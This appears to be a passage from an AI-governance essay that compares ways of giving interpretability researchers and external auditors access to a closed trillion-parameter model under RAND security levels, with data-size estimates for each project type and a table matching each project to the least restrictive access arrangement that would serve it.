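Suppose a developer has a closed trillion-parameter model with a width of 16,384 and wants SL3 protection. Each project below is meant to answer a question about this particular model, so an open-weight substitute is useful only for practice.

To label a feature, a researcher reads passages of text that activate it strongly and writes down what the passages have in common. For a thousand features, at 20 passages of 150 bytes per feature, this requires only 3 MB of data, which an activation interface can supply. A million features would require 3 GB, so a model inside the room should write the labels and send out only those, which total 60 MB.

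Training a dictionary has to happen beside the model, because the activations from one layer could take up 33 TB. A remote execution service can run the training and return a few scores. The procedure is fairly standard, so the security team could approve one program and let researchers change its settings. The finished dictionary would stay inside, where the labelling project could use it.

A researcher editing circuits might switch off 10,000 features one at a time and measure how each affects the model's answer. At four bytes per measurement, the results take up 40 KB. Remote execution is enough for this, and much better than a fixed interface because the researcher can change the experiment after each result.

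For fine-tuning, the researcher sends in training examples, and the developer's software adjusts the model and keeps the new version inside. The researcher can then query it through the usual text interface. This fits RAND's alternative A as long as the developer controls the loss function.

Outside auditors can start with an interface that provides the model's full written reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and the developer's internal steering controls. If they need to follow up unexpected results with their own code, they can move to remote execution. They need the isolated room for an open-ended search that uses many large outputs or altered copies of the model.

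| Project | Least restrictive arrangement that would serve | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling features | Activation interface | Testing the labels with new kinds of edit would need remote execution |
| Training a dictionary | Remote execution | A method that alters copies of the whole model would need the room |
| Editing circuits | Remote execution | Reading the weight matrices themselves would need the room |
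| Fine-tuning | Vetted fine-tuning function | A custom loss function would need an output cap or the room |
| Outside audit | Broad interface, then remote execution | An open-ended search, or distrust of the developer's software, would need the room |

An auditor using an interface can't be sure which model is answering, so a developer could send back results from a better-behaved version. Confidential computing may eventually help, since a chip can prove which software it is running and a similar check could cover the weights. Until these checks are reliable, an auditor who distrusts the developer has a good reason to ask for an air-gapped room and to bring someone who can check what is running in it.

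A stronger attacker would change most of these answers. Under RAND's SL5 rules, researchers who could use remote execution at SL3 would have to go into the building, though they could still develop their methods outside on open-weight models.
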